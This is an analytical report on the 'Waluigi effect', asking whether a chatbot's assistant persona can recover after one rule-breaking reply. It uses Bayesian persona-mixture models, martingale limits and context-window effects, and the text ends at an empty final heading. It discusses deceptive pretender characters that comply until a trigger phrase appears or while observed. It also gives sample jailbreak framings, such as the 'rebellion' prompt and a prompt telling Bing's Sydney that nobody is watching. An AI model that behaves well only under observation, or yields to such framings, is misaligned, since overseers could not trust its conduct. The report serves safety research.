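# One-way persona flips in language models: can an assistant character be restored once it has broken its rules?

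## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

A one-way persona flip is a hypothetical failure of AI chatbots. A chatbot that has been speaking as a polite, rule-following assistant breaks its rules once and speaks as a different character from that line on, and no later good behaviour can bring the assistant back. The idea comes from Cleo Nardo's essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2023. The title refers to Nintendo's Mario games, in which Luigi is the hero's good-natured brother and Waluigi is Luigi's spiteful rival. Nardo's argument depends on a particular picture of what a language model does, and most of the later disagreement is about that picture.

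### Predicting the next word

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a given text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this distribution as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the lengthened text.

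Because of this loop, whatever a chatbot has already written, rude or polite, becomes part of the input for its next line, and the whole dispute depends on this. The network does not change during a conversation, so the text is the only record of what has happened. The model can use only a limited stretch of that text, called the context window, and a line that has dropped out of the window no longer directly affects its output.

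As Shanahan and colleagues describe it, a developer can turn a predictor into a chatbot by interleaving the user's text with the model's and adding a hidden preamble that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then something that such an assistant would say. Developers add post-training, a further round of training that uses example dialogues, feedback and reinforcement learning (in which replies that score well become more likely). Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the purpose of post-training as refining one character, whom they call the Assistant. The assistant character is the helpful, rule-following persona that developers train a chatbot to speak as.

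Post-training does not remove the underlying text predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued the text as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file, adding closing brackets and a version number for the programming language instead of a poem.

### A simulator of characters

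Much of the text on the internet is people talking, and to predict what someone will say next, a language model has to capture something about the speaker. For this reason, a writer using the name Janus proposed in 2022 thinking of a language model as a simulator and the speakers in its output as characters it simulates. Shanahan and colleagues took up this proposal. In their account, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, although a character can behave as though it has both.

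They add that the model does not choose one character and stick to it, and they explain this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and remember it, but the chatbot gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out more objects. If the user asks for the solution, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had not chosen one beforehand.

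Shanahan and colleagues think of the character the same way. At any point in a conversation, many characters fit what the chatbot has said, and the next line narrows them down. The opening description of the assistant is short, and the conversation can extend or overwrite it, so a user may lead a chatbot into a role its designers never intended.

They offer this as a vocabulary for describing behaviour, and they decline to say whether anything inside the network corresponds to the separate characters. They are also describing the model before reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues find the picture useful but leave open how well it fits a modern assistant. At one end of the range of views they set out, the trained model is like an operating system, a neutral engine that runs the assistant character and has no other aims. At the other end, it is an alien agent that wears the character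 as a mask, usually nicknamed the "shoggoth" after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. In between is a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Nardo's argument belongs near the operating-system end, since it involves only the characters.

### The anti-croissant chatbot

Nardo starts from a familiar trick, in which the user describes the person who will answer a question before putting it to the model. The user might write that Alice is smart, honest and helpful, and never repeats common misconceptions. This tends to improve the answers, because people described this way on the internet are more often right. Exaggeration backfires, however. If Jane is described as perfectly honest with an IQ of 9000, the text resembles bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make foolish mistakes to serve the plot. Adding a sentence that says the story is true does not help, since that sentence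 may also come from an unreliable narrator. A description is only evidence about a character and cannot guarantee what the character is like.

The central example applies this to a rule. Someone wants a chatbot that is hostile to croissants and writes a short dialogue for the model to continue. Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees that they are terrible, boos France, and says he is a patriot who eats only a full English breakfast. The user's questions follow, and the model writes Bob's replies.

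Nardo asks us to read this as the first page of a novel. Bob may sincerely hate croissants, or he may live under a regime that dictates opinions about breakfast and be pretending to hate them while he waits for a rebellion. Everything Bob has said so far fits both readings. Nardo calls the sincere Bob a "luigi" and the pretender a "waluigi". In plainer terms, the luigi is the rule-follower, who sincerely keeps the rules, and the waluigi is the opposite character, who has the reverse traits and may pretend to be the rule-follower. Nardo gives separate reasons, drawn from how rules and villains appear in stories, for why the hidden character should be an opposite and not just a different person.

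According to Nardo, the chatbot is at this stage neither of the two Bobs. It is a "superposition" of them. The word comes from quantum physics, but nothing quantum is involved, and "persona mixture" says the same with less mystery: the probabilities for the next words are a weighted average over the characters who could be speaking. With only two characters, and with w for the weight of the opposite character,

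P(next words) = (1 − w) × P(next words | rule-follower) + w × P(next words | opposite character).

A reply is deviant if it breaks the assistant character's rules, as it would if Bob praised a croissant. On each turn, the opposite character drops the pretence and deviates openly with probability q, and the rule-follower slips with a much smaller probability ε. If the opposite character has weight w, the chance that the chatbot's next reply is deviant is (1 − w)ε + wq. For example, if w is one tenth, the opposite character deviates openly on one turn in five, and the rule-follower slips once in a thousand turns, the chance is about 2.1 per cent, nearly all of it due to the opposite character.

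Nardo's essay averages the characters' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, but in a reply to a reader Nardo averages the probabilities, as the formula above does. In an average of logits, a character who finds a reply almost impossible can make it very unlikely overall, even if other characters would readily say it, whereas in an average of probabilities that character just adds almost nothing to the reply's probability. The probability version is the one that fits the rest of the argument, in which the weights shift during the conversation in what Nardo calls a roughly Bayesian way. A character gains weight when the text is something that character would have been likely to say, and loses weight when it is not.

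Nardo also uses this picture to explain jailbreaks, the prompts users write to get chatbots to break their rules. On this theory, the badly behaved character is in the mixture from the start, so the user only has to write the kind of scene in which he would show himself, not trick or bully a well-behaved character. For example, the user might tell Bob that they belong to the rebellion and have come to set him free.

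### Three claims under one name

The essay runs together three claims, which need different evidence:

- (a) Training a model to have a trait makes it easier to elicit the opposite trait.
- (b) One deviant act shifts the weights sharply towards the opposite character.
- (c) The shift is permanent: later compliant behaviour does not bring the rule-follower back.

Nardo's formal definition of the Waluigi effect covers only (a). "Training" in that definition includes prompting, which is the only training the croissant chatbot has had, because Nardo treats prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alike as ways of singling out a character. Claims (b) and (c) come later in the essay, as part of what Nardo labels a tentative conjecture. Nardo argues that openly breaking the rules is strong evidence for the opposite character, since that character is likely to do it and the rule-follower is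 very unlikely to. No behaviour is equally strong evidence for the rule-follower, because the opposite character may be pretending. A single line can therefore make the rule-follower "permanently vanish" from the mixture. Nardo cites as evidence published conversations with Microsoft's Bing Chat, in which the chatbot turned hostile and, in Nardo's reading, never turned friendly again. Nardo also concludes that a chatbot will end up as the opposite character if the conversation goes on long enough.

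Some later writers use the name for only part of this. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, define the Waluigi effect as (a) alone. They prove, within a mathematical model of a network as a pool of sub-agents, that under certain conditions strengthening a benevolent component must also strengthen one that opposes it. Their theorem concerns how the weights change when someone strengthens the good component and the overall behaviour has to stay close to what it was. It does not address what happens after a deviant act in the middle of a conversation, so it is not evidence for or against (b) or (c). They also warn that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for parts of the model, which need not match any identifiable persona inside a real network.

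Training might also make the opposite character very hard to elicit, so that (a) is false, while the rare deviation could still be impossible to reverse. Or a deviation might be easy to provoke but gone by the next turn. Testing (a) requires comparing a model before and after training. Testing (b) requires comparing replies that follow a deviant act with replies to the same questions without that act. Testing (c) takes longer, because the conversation has to continue after a deviation to see whether the model returns to the assistant character, which is called re-entry. This report is about the one-way flip, which is (b) and (c) together.

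"Permanent" here means only that, according to Nardo, the deviant line's effect on the conversation containing it cannot be undone. The conversation does not change the network, so a user who starts a new conversation gets the original mixture back.

### Attractors and absorbing states

Nardo's conjecture, as first worded, was that the opposite characters are "attractor states" of the model. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary defines an attractor as a value or set of values towards which a system tends over enough time, and compares the system to a ball rolling across a smooth landscape into a basin. An attractor is thus where a system tends to go from nearby, and a ball at the bottom of a basin may still leave if something pushes it hard enough.

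An absorbing state, by contrast, is one that a process can enter but never leave. The term comes from the theory of Markov chains, which are processes that move from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the present state. An absorbing state need not attract the process, which may move among other states for a very long time before it happens to enter. Claim (c), taken literally, is that the flipped condition is absorbing.

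When readers pressed Nardo on the difference in the comments below the essay, Nardo conceded that "attractor" was perhaps the wrong technical word. Nardo had meant to point out an asymmetry. The rule-follower's weight grows slowly and can fall again, whereas the opposite character's weight can jump to 100 per cent in a single token and stay there. One reader objected that fiction also has good characters who pretend to be bad. Nardo accepted that some weight therefore remains on the rule-follower even after the chatbot goes rogue, but guessed that it was small. In another reply, which Nardo called more pedantic and less dramatic than the essay, Nardo no longer presented the flip as inevitable and described the flipped states as "approximately-absorbing classes", meaning groups of states that the process rarely leaves. Nardo added that a chatbot can fall into other such classes, for example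 by repeating the same word without end.

The revised wording is weaker than it may look, because what counts as "rarely" depends on the length of the conversation. Suppose a flipped chatbot has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance per turn of returning to the assistant character. Over fifty more turns, it will stay flipped about 95 times in 100, and the user could not distinguish this from a true absorbing state. Over two thousand turns, it will return at least once about 86 times in 100. If the chance is instead one in five per turn, only about a tenth of flipped chatbots would last even ten turns without returning. Return is possible in all three cases, but only the fifty-turn chat resembles what Nardo described.

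An agent, a model that carries out a task by running code, searching files or sending messages, may now take hundreds of steps, and before each one it processes a record of what it has already done. If (b) and (c) both hold, one bad step early in that record spoils everything after it. Corrections and reminders of the rules would be useless, and the only safe response would be to discard the record and any work it contains. An attacker would need to succeed only once. If (b) holds without (c), the same bad step is a reason to intervene quickly, and a well-chosen correction may be enough. Nardo went further, concluding from the theory as a whole that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method of post-training at the time, is "irreparably inadequate" as a solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Besides (b) and (c), that conclusion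 requires that such training leaves the pretenders in place, since a pretender who behaves well under observation earns the same approval as a sincere rule-follower.

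## Why would one deviant act outweigh many compliant ones?

Nardo's argument for (b) and (c), the sharp shift and its permanence, rests on an observation about manners in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*: "Polite people are always polite; rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite." This is hard to dispute as a rule of thumb, but it includes no numbers, so we can't tell from it whether one deviant act outweighs five compliant ones, fifty, or any number of them.

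In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a follow-up from later the same month, Nardo (2023) wrote the persona mixture as a formula. It assigns a weight to every process that might be producing the text and uses Bayes' rule to set the weights. Two processes, the rule-follower and the opposite character, are enough to show how the argument works. Whether real models update this way is a separate, empirical question.

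### Bayes' rule for two characters

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. With only two candidates it is easiest to work in odds. The odds of the opposite character are its probability divided by the rule-follower's, or w / (1 − w), so a weight of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. After each reply,

new odds = old odds × P(reply | opposite character) / P(reply | rule-follower).

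The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reply is under one character than under the other. The reply affects the odds only through this ratio, so a reply that both characters would write equally often leaves the odds unchanged, however charming or shocking it is.

The opposite character deviates with probability q per turn and the rule-follower with probability ε, so there are only two ratios to keep track of:

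- a deviant act multiplies the odds of the opposite character by q / ε;
- a compliant act multiplies them by (1 − q) / (1 − ε), which is a little less than 1.

If q and ε stay the same from turn to turn, these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each deviant act adds a fixed amount to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and each compliant act subtracts a fixed amount. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the number of compliant acts that one deviant act outweighs.

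### If the rule-follower never slips

Nardo's observation has polite people *always* polite, which means ε = 0. The ratio q / ε then has a zero underneath, so it is safer to compute the rule-follower's probability directly:

P(rule-follower | deviant act) = (1 − w) × 0 / [(1 − w) × 0 + w × q] = 0.

This holds for any w and q above zero, however small, and no matter how long the chatbot has behaved well. It is also permanent, because every later update multiplies the rule-follower's weight, which is already zero.

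Compliant acts cannot rule out a character that sometimes deviates. If it deviates on one turn in ten, each compliant reply multiplies its odds by 0.9. Fifty in a row reduce its probability from 1 per cent to about 0.005 per cent, and a single deviant reply then raises it to 100 per cent. In the strict case, then, (b) and (c) both follow from the arithmetic.

This argument depends on the rule-follower's weight falling to exactly zero, but Nardo's wording is looser than that. In the essay, the rule-follower vanishes because praising croissants is "implausible" for such a character. Elsewhere, Nardo describes prompts reducing unwanted characters to "near-zero". If the act is implausible but still possible, the rule-follower keeps some weight, which can grow back.

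Tomek Korbak, commenting below Nardo's follow-up, pointed out that a language model never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero. Its last step, a function called softmax, converts raw scores into probabilities that are all greater than zero. Strictly speaking, there are therefore no absorbing states, and a waluigi can always switch back to a luigi. Nardo replied that exact zeros would occur at temperature zero, a setting at which the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. That is correct, but it makes good behaviour just as absorbing as bad. At temperature zero, a chatbot whose most likely reply is compliant will never deviate unless someone else writes the deviant line.

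Korbak's point guarantees only that ε is above zero, and it might still be astronomically small. But there are also more ordinary ways for a rule-follower to write a line that looks deviant, which is reason to think ε is larger. A Bob who sincerely hates croissants might praise one sarcastically, quote a friend who loves them, or misread the question. Fiction also has good characters who pretend to be bad, as the reader mentioned earlier objected. ε includes the probability of all these cases.

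### If it slips now and then

Suppose that the opposite character starts with a weight of w = 0.01 and deviates openly on one turn in ten (q = 0.1), and that the rule-follower slips once in a thousand turns (ε = 0.001). A deviant act multiplies the odds of the opposite character by 0.1 / 0.001 = 100. A compliant act multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.999, which is the same as dividing them by 1.11. The number of compliant acts that cancel one deviant act is

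n = ln(q / ε) / ln((1 − ε) / (1 − q)) = ln 100 / ln 1.11 ≈ 4.61 / 0.104 ≈ 44.

So Nardo is right that the evidence is very lopsided, but 44 compliant replies are enough to offset one deviant reply. If the chatbot deviates on its first turn, the probability of the opposite character rises from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. It then falls to 26 per cent after 10 compliant replies, 11 per cent after 20, and back to 1 per cent after 44.

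The result also depends on what came before. If the same deviant act follows fifty compliant ones, it still multiplies the odds of the opposite character by 100, but those odds have already shrunk to about 1 in 18,000, so the character's probability rises to only about 0.5 per cent. Most likely, the rule-follower slipped, and the next reply will almost certainly be compliant. For that one line to raise the opposite character's probability to 99 per cent, the rule-follower would have to slip less than once in about 19 million turns.

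With constant q and ε, the order of events makes no difference. One deviant act followed by fifty compliant ones gives the same 0.5 per cent as fifty compliant acts followed by a deviant one. Good behaviour after the deviation counts for as much as good behaviour before it, which is the opposite of what (c) requires.

We can settle very little of this without knowing ε, the rate at which the rule-follower slips. The table below varies ε and holds w at 0.01 and q at 0.1.

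| Rule-follower slips once in | A deviant act multiplies the odds by | Opposite character after a deviant first turn | Compliant acts needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 turns | 2 | 2% | 13 |
| 100 turns | 10 | 9% | 24 |
| 1,000 turns | 100 | 50% | 44 |
| 10,000 turns | 1,000 | 91% | 66 |
| 1,000,000 turns | 100,000 | 99.9% | 109 |
| never | no limit | 100% | no number is enough |

The effect in claim (b) ranges from negligible to overwhelming depending on the row, and claim (c) holds only in the last row. Even if the rule-follower slips only once in a million turns, 109 compliant replies offset one deviant act, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as the slip rate falls. A thirty-turn chat is still too short for that recovery.

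The table also suggests that ε differs between kinds of deviant act. A sincere croissant-hater might well concede that a croissant smells nice, so that remark from Bob belongs near the top of the table, while joining the breakfast rebellion belongs near the bottom. Nardo's argument is strongest for acts that a sincere character would almost never commit by accident, in jest or through a misunderstanding.

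### How well does the opposite character pretend?

The other quantity, q, has a less obvious effect. A compliant act can never divide the odds of the opposite character by more than 1 / (1 − q), whatever the value of ε. A deviant act multiplies those odds by q / ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. The limit on compliant acts is a precise version of Nardo's statement that no behaviour is likely for the rule-follower and very unlikely for a character who is imitating it.

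How much compliant behavior can count against the opposite character depends on how well that character imitates a compliant one. One reader of *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gave the example of an opposite character that complies only half the time. Each compliant line then halves its odds, and ten of them divide the odds by about a thousand. Nardo replied that training would already have removed characters that imitate so poorly. The remaining ones would be deceptive from the start, each with its own trigger phrase that makes it stop pretending.

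This reply makes the argument stronger but changes what it predicts. If the pretender deviates less often, a deviant act shifts the odds less, but the shift takes longer to undo. Suppose the pretender deviates on one turn in a hundred instead of one in ten, with ε still at one in a thousand. A deviant act now multiplies the odds by 10 instead of 100, so a deviation on the first turn raises the probability of the opposite character to only 9 per cent. But compliance is now almost uninformative, so it takes about 254 compliant acts to cancel one deviant act.

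The extreme case is a pretender that always complies until it meets its trigger phrase. On ordinary turns it behaves just like the rule-follower, so compliance there has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and doesn't change the odds, either before or after the deviation. If the pretender returns to perfect pretence right after being triggered, its weight stays where the deviation put it. This is the strongest case for permanence that doesn't require a rule-follower who never slips. A compliant reply when the trigger phrase is present would be evidence for the rule-follower, but running that test requires knowing the phrase.

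### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

Nardo also says that the asymmetry between the two characters is "formally connected" to the asymmetry of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution, Q, is from another, P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. In the present setting it has a simple meaning. If P is really the source of the replies, D(P ‖ Q) is the amount by which one reply raises the log-odds of P against Q, on average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 4.6 nats is a factor of 100 in the odds. The measure is asymmetric because the average is taken over what P does, so swapping P and Q usually gives a different number.

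For the characters in the worked example, if the opposite character is speaking, the average evidence in its favour is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999) ≈ 0.46 − 0.09 = 0.37 nats per turn.

If the rule-follower is speaking, the average evidence in *its* favour is

0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.9) + 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.1) ≈ 0.104 − 0.005 = 0.10 nats per turn.

The asymmetry is in the direction Nardo describes, but it is a factor of less than four, compared with 44 in the single-event comparison. It is smaller because the opposite character pretends to follow the rules on nine turns out of ten, and each of those turns is slight evidence that it is the rule-follower. Shifting the odds by a factor of 100 takes roughly 13 turns on average when the opposite character is speaking and roughly 46 when the rule-follower is. An observer would therefore identify the opposite character sooner, but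 would eventually identify the rule-follower too.

In the strict case, where ε = 0, the contrast is as stark as Nardo suggests. The divergence is infinite in one direction and about 0.105 nats in the other. But it is infinite only because ε is exactly zero. If the rule-follower slips even once in a million turns, the divergences are about 1.06 and 0.105 nats, which differ by a factor of about ten.

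The divergence measures how fast evidence accumulates about who is speaking. It gives no information about whether the weights can move back afterwards, so it bears on (b) but not on (c).

### Can good behaviour undo a deviation?

The figure of 44 compliant acts depends on the assumption that the opposite character deviates on one turn in ten both before and after it has revealed itself. A Bob who has just announced that he adores croissants would have to go back to denouncing them nine times out of ten.

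If he did, the flip would be hard to notice. After a deviation on the first turn, the opposite character has half the weight but deviates on only a tenth of its turns, so the next reply has about a 5 per cent chance of being deviant. That is about 25 times the chance at the start, but a user would still see a polite chatbot nearly all the time. The chatbots Nardo had in mind became hostile and, on Nardo's reading, stayed hostile. A character like that has stopped pretending, so compliance is no longer weak evidence against it.

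Suppose that after exposure the opposite character deviates on 90 per cent of its turns and complies on 10 per cent, while the rule-follower complies on 99.9 per cent. Each compliant act then divides the odds of the opposite character by about 10 instead of 1.11, so about two compliant acts cancel the first deviation. If the opposite character deviated on 50 per cent of its turns, it would take about seven.

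Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* gives a toy model in which the rule-follower always prints a friendly token. The opposite character starts with a weight of 0.1 and prints a friendly token nine times out of ten until an unfriendly one appears in the context window, after which it prints only unfriendly ones. The first unfriendly token rules out the rule-follower for good, because its slip rate is exactly zero. If its slip rate were one in a thousand, that token would raise the opposite character's weight to about 92 per cent. The next token would still be friendly about one time in twelve, which would be conclusive evidence for the rule-follower and raise its weight to 100 per cent. The model needs the exact zero to make the flip irreversible, because its opposite character stops pretending to be friendly once exposed.

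Nardo's remark about manners therefore gives two separate reasons a flip could be permanent. The first is that polite people are *always* polite, which is enough by itself but must hold without exception. The second is that rude people are *sometimes* polite, which must remain true even after everyone has heard them be rude. If neither claim holds, a few well-behaved replies are enough evidence to reverse the flip.

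The second route came up when a reader tried the jailbreak from *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* on ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave one harmful answer, then returned to being the well-behaved assistant on further requests. Nardo asked why the reader attributed the refusal to a luigi rather than a deceptive waluigi. The reader was about 90 per cent confident that ChatGPT was not being deceptive, partly because sincerity is the simpler explanation and partly because nearly everything ChatGPT writes fits a helpful assistant. In the two-character model, if the probability of the opposite character is 50 per cent after the first deviation, a single refusal lowers it only to 48 per cent when that character still pretends nine times in ten, but to 9 per cent when it now pretends one time in ten. A refusal is therefore weak evidence without knowing how often an exposed pretender keeps pretending, which Nardo's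 theory does not specify.

The flip may still be hard to reverse in a weaker sense. Compliant replies would restore the rule-follower, but the chatbot has to write them, and a mixture dominated by the opposite character seldom will. After one deviation in the worked example, the two characters are level, and a chatbot left to itself has about an even chance of producing the two compliant replies it needs. After two deviations in a row, with the opposite character deviating on 90 per cent of its turns, that character is at 99.9 per cent. It then takes three compliant replies to bring the two characters level again, and the chance that the chatbot writes three in succession is about one in five hundred. To an observer, this would look much like a permanent change. But if compliant replies carry weight and are only rare, it may be enough for somebody to prompt or supply them, which would not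 help if they carried no weight.

The reader who brought up good characters pretending to be bad suggested a way to do this with Bing Chat, code-named Sydney. The user congratulates the chatbot on having fooled its creators into thinking it hostile, and adds that now nobody is watching, the two of them can be friends again. This gives a reason why a friendly character would have written the earlier hostile lines. In Bayesian terms, it raises the probability of those lines under the friendly character, and so shrinks the likelihood ratio favouring the hostile one, without adding new evidence of good behaviour.

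Nardo doubted that getting such a character back would help much. Nardo called it a double agent because it is still deceptive and manipulative, and it will still give out the forbidden information to keep its cover. On this view, the user may get back a friendly character but not the original assistant, which wasn't pretending.

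## Does a long conversation make the flip inevitable?

The calculations so far assume that a deviant act has already happened. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* also gives a reason why such an act is bound to happen in a long enough conversation: the chatbot has a real chance of going rogue at every token. If it also cannot return to the assistant character, it will eventually go rogue and stay that way.

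That reasoning works if the risk stays the same. At a constant 1 per cent per turn, a chatbot has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 turns and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500. But a reader called leogao objected in a comment on the essay that the risk shrinks. If there is any chance at the start that the chatbot is a sincere rule-follower, each compliant turn makes it a little more likely that it will never flip. According to leogao, concluding that the flip is certain requires setting that initial chance to zero, which assumes the conclusion.

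Vivek Hebbar added an example with two letters. The rule-follower always writes A, the opposite character writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start with equal weight. The chance of a B on the first turn is 25 per cent. Each A halves the odds of the opposite character, so the chance of a B falls to 17 per cent on the second turn, 10 per cent on the third and 6 per cent on the fourth. The chance that a B *ever* appears is 50 per cent, the same as the opposite character's starting weight. Nearly all the risk comes early. After ten As in a row, the chance of ever seeing a B is about one in a thousand.

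Nardo replied that the objectors might be right about the maths, and fell back on the pretenders with trigger phrases described earlier.

### A fair game

Hebbar's result holds well beyond this example. Suppose a chatbot draws every reply from the persona mixture and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its conversations then have exactly the same probabilities as if someone had picked one character at the start, choosing the opposite character with probability w, and let that character speak throughout. A longer conversation therefore does not change which character was picked.

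The opposite character's probability is a martingale, a sequence of random values in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present one. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but has an average change of zero.

To check this for the two characters, let p be the current probability of the opposite character. The next reply is deviant with probability pq + (1 − p)ε, and the new probability is then pq divided by that same quantity. When we multiply the two to get the expected value, the quantity cancels and leaves pq. In the same way, a compliant reply contributes p(1 − q). The total is

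pq + p(1 − q) = p.

With the earlier numbers (p = 0.01, q = 0.1, ε = 0.001), the next reply has about a 0.2 per cent chance of raising p from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Otherwise p falls to 0.90 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes balance exactly, so the asymmetry that Nardo noticed is real but does not make the process drift towards the opposite character on average.

This limits how often a flip can happen. For a martingale that is never negative and starts at w, the chance that it ever reaches a level c is at most w / c. If we stop the process when it reaches c, its expected value is still w. The conversations that reached c contribute at least c each, so they make up at most a fraction w / c of the total. If the opposite character starts at 1 per cent, it reaches 90 per cent in at most 1.1 per cent of conversations, however long they are.

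The limit applies to the probability of the opposite character, not the probability of a deviant act. A rule-follower that slips once in a thousand turns will almost certainly slip in five thousand, but after a long clean record, one slip hardly changes the odds that the opposite character is speaking. As long as the characters keep behaving differently, evidence builds up until p settles near 0 or 1, and p settles near 1 in a fraction w of conversations. A longer conversation makes it clearer which character is speaking, but it doesn't make the opposite character more likely.

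Trigger phrases don't get round the limit by themselves. If a user happens to write one, and the model treats the user's words as equally likely under either character, the next reply will be strong evidence of which character is present. But the chatbot still draws that reply from the mixture, so the opposite character appears only as often as its weight allows. The limit applies to each conversation, so a service with a million conversations a day could still have about 11,000 flips daily.

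Pretenders of this kind do prevent certainty. One reader suggested that the rule-follower's probability might rise and then level off at, say, 80 per cent, because new evidence of sincerity gets harder to find. This can happen if the two characters behave identically on every turn that occurs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of the problem. If a system's behaviour depends on cues that go along with being tested, a finite set of observations may not single out one hypothesis about its alignment. The result assumes that the hypotheses include some that agree on everything tested and differ elsewhere, as the rule-follower and a perfect pretender do.

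Nardo later stated the martingale property too, writing in the ninth of the *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* that the expected change in the characters' weights is exactly zero with an unlimited context window. With a limited window it is only approximately zero, and Nardo thought the opposite character's weight would tend to rise.

A limited window is one of three things that can break the fair game. Another is a user whose messages are themselves evidence for the opposite character, since the chatbot did not draw those messages from the mixture. The third is a model that doesn't follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a deviant reply multiplied the odds by 1,000 when it should have multiplied them by 100. In the worked example, the expected probability of the opposite character after one turn would then be 1.08 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models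 overreact in this way.

### Is there a character who stays sincere forever?

leogao's objection works only if a character who keeps the rules forever has some starting probability. A reader called TekhneMakre asked why a language model's behaviour should come from a distribution that includes such a character.

A model could give a character the same one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping at every turn of a story, however long the story has gone on without a flip. This model is still a mixture of characters: one who flips on the first turn, one who flips on the second, and so on without end. Their weights add up to 1, which leaves nothing for a character who never flips. leogao's prior of zero on that character is then a fair description of the model.

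This is consistent with the limit of w / c, because every character in the mixture eventually turns, so w is now 1. Such a chatbot would flip in about 5 per cent of fifty-turn conversations and 86 per cent of two-thousand-turn ones. Behaviour can be described as whole lifetimes or as rules for the next step. TekhneMakre made the point informally that these two descriptions suggest different natural priors, and that a prior that rules nothing out in one description may rule something out in the other.

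The mathematics doesn't determine which prior a trained model has. Its training documents are all finite, so none shows a character being sincere forever. But a good predictor should learn that a person who has been polite for three hundred pages is less likely to change on the next page than someone who has been polite for one. leogao's argument works only if the risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough that the total risk stays below 1.

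### A ten-turn memory

Tom Shlomi and Abram Demski defended Nardo's original conclusion with a different argument. The context window is limited, so old compliant acts drop out as new ones come in, and evidence for the rule-follower can't accumulate forever. Demski said the probability of the opposite character gets very small but doesn't go to zero, so the flip eventually happens.

Shlomi gave Hebbar's chatbot a memory of ten turns and changed the opposite character so that it writes only B after its first B, since it then has no reason to pretend. After ten As, the opposite character's probability is 1/1025. In an unlimited window, an eleventh A would lower this further. Here the eleventh A pushes out the first, so the window still holds ten As and the probability stays at 1/1025 for as long as the As continue. The chance of a B on each turn is half that, or 1 in 2,050.

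About half of these chatbots flip within the first ten turns. The rest take 2,050 turns on average, but all of them flip eventually. None returns to following the rules, because after the flip the window always contains a B, which the rule-follower never writes.

The length of the wait depends heavily on the numbers. If the window holds k turns and is full of compliant replies, and the rule-follower never slips, then

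average wait = [1 + ((1 − w) / w) × (1 − q)^(−k)] / q turns.

| Opposite character deviates once in | 10-turn window, w = 1/2 | 100-turn window, w = 1/2 | 10-turn window, w = 0.01 | 100-turn window, w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 2,050 turns | 2.5 × 10³⁰ turns | 203,000 turns | 2.5 × 10³² turns |
| 10 turns | 39 turns | 376,000 turns | 2,850 turns | 37 million turns |
| 100 turns | 211 turns | 373 turns | 11,000 turns | 27,100 turns |

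The argument for inevitability applies equally to a flip that happens within an afternoon and one that would not happen in the lifetime of the universe. With a 100-turn window, a character that deviates every other turn is no threat, because a hundred compliant replies all but rule it out. A character that deviates once in a hundred turns can easily comply for a hundred turns, so a full window of good behaviour is weak evidence against it.

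The wait for a flip is shortest, roughly, when the pretender reveals itself about once per context window. If it keeps to once per window, a window ten times longer makes the wait only about ten times longer. This is the best version of the limited-memory argument, and it fits Nardo's view that training removes the clumsy pretenders first. It still requires a pretender with the right timing and enough starting weight.

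Chatbots may not lose their memory this way in practice. Neel Nanda, commenting on Nardo's *Remarks*, predicted that nearly all the interesting behaviour would happen before any text was deleted from GPT-4's window of 32,768 tokens, which holds more than three hundred turns of a hundred tokens each. Nardo was tempted to defer to Nanda, but expected people to find ways to fill a window of any size. Roger Dearnaley, another reader, pointed out a milder kind of forgetting, in which models get worse at recalling what is in a text as it gets longer, especially in the middle.

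Developers can also choose what to delete. A reader, Robert_AIZI, observed that a program could keep the opening instructions and remove the oldest dialogue. Robert_AIZI assumed that ChatGPT worked this way, since otherwise users could have broken it by typing until its hidden instructions were deleted. In Robert_AIZI's version of Nardo's toy model, a special opening token guarantees that the chatbot is friendly. The chatbot stays friendly forever if the program keeps that token, but eventually flips if the program deletes it. Real instructions are weaker than that token, so keeping them holds w down and delays the flip but doesn't prevent it.

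Shlomi expected other imperfections to have the same effect as a short memory, because many small updates in favour of the rule-follower are harder to keep track of than one big update against it. This is a plausible guess about how models fail. One reader thought flips happened sooner than a short memory alone could explain, given the size of GPT-3's window. Another replied that they had never seen it happen and suspected the examples of quick flips were cherry-picked.

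### Forgetting the bad acts too

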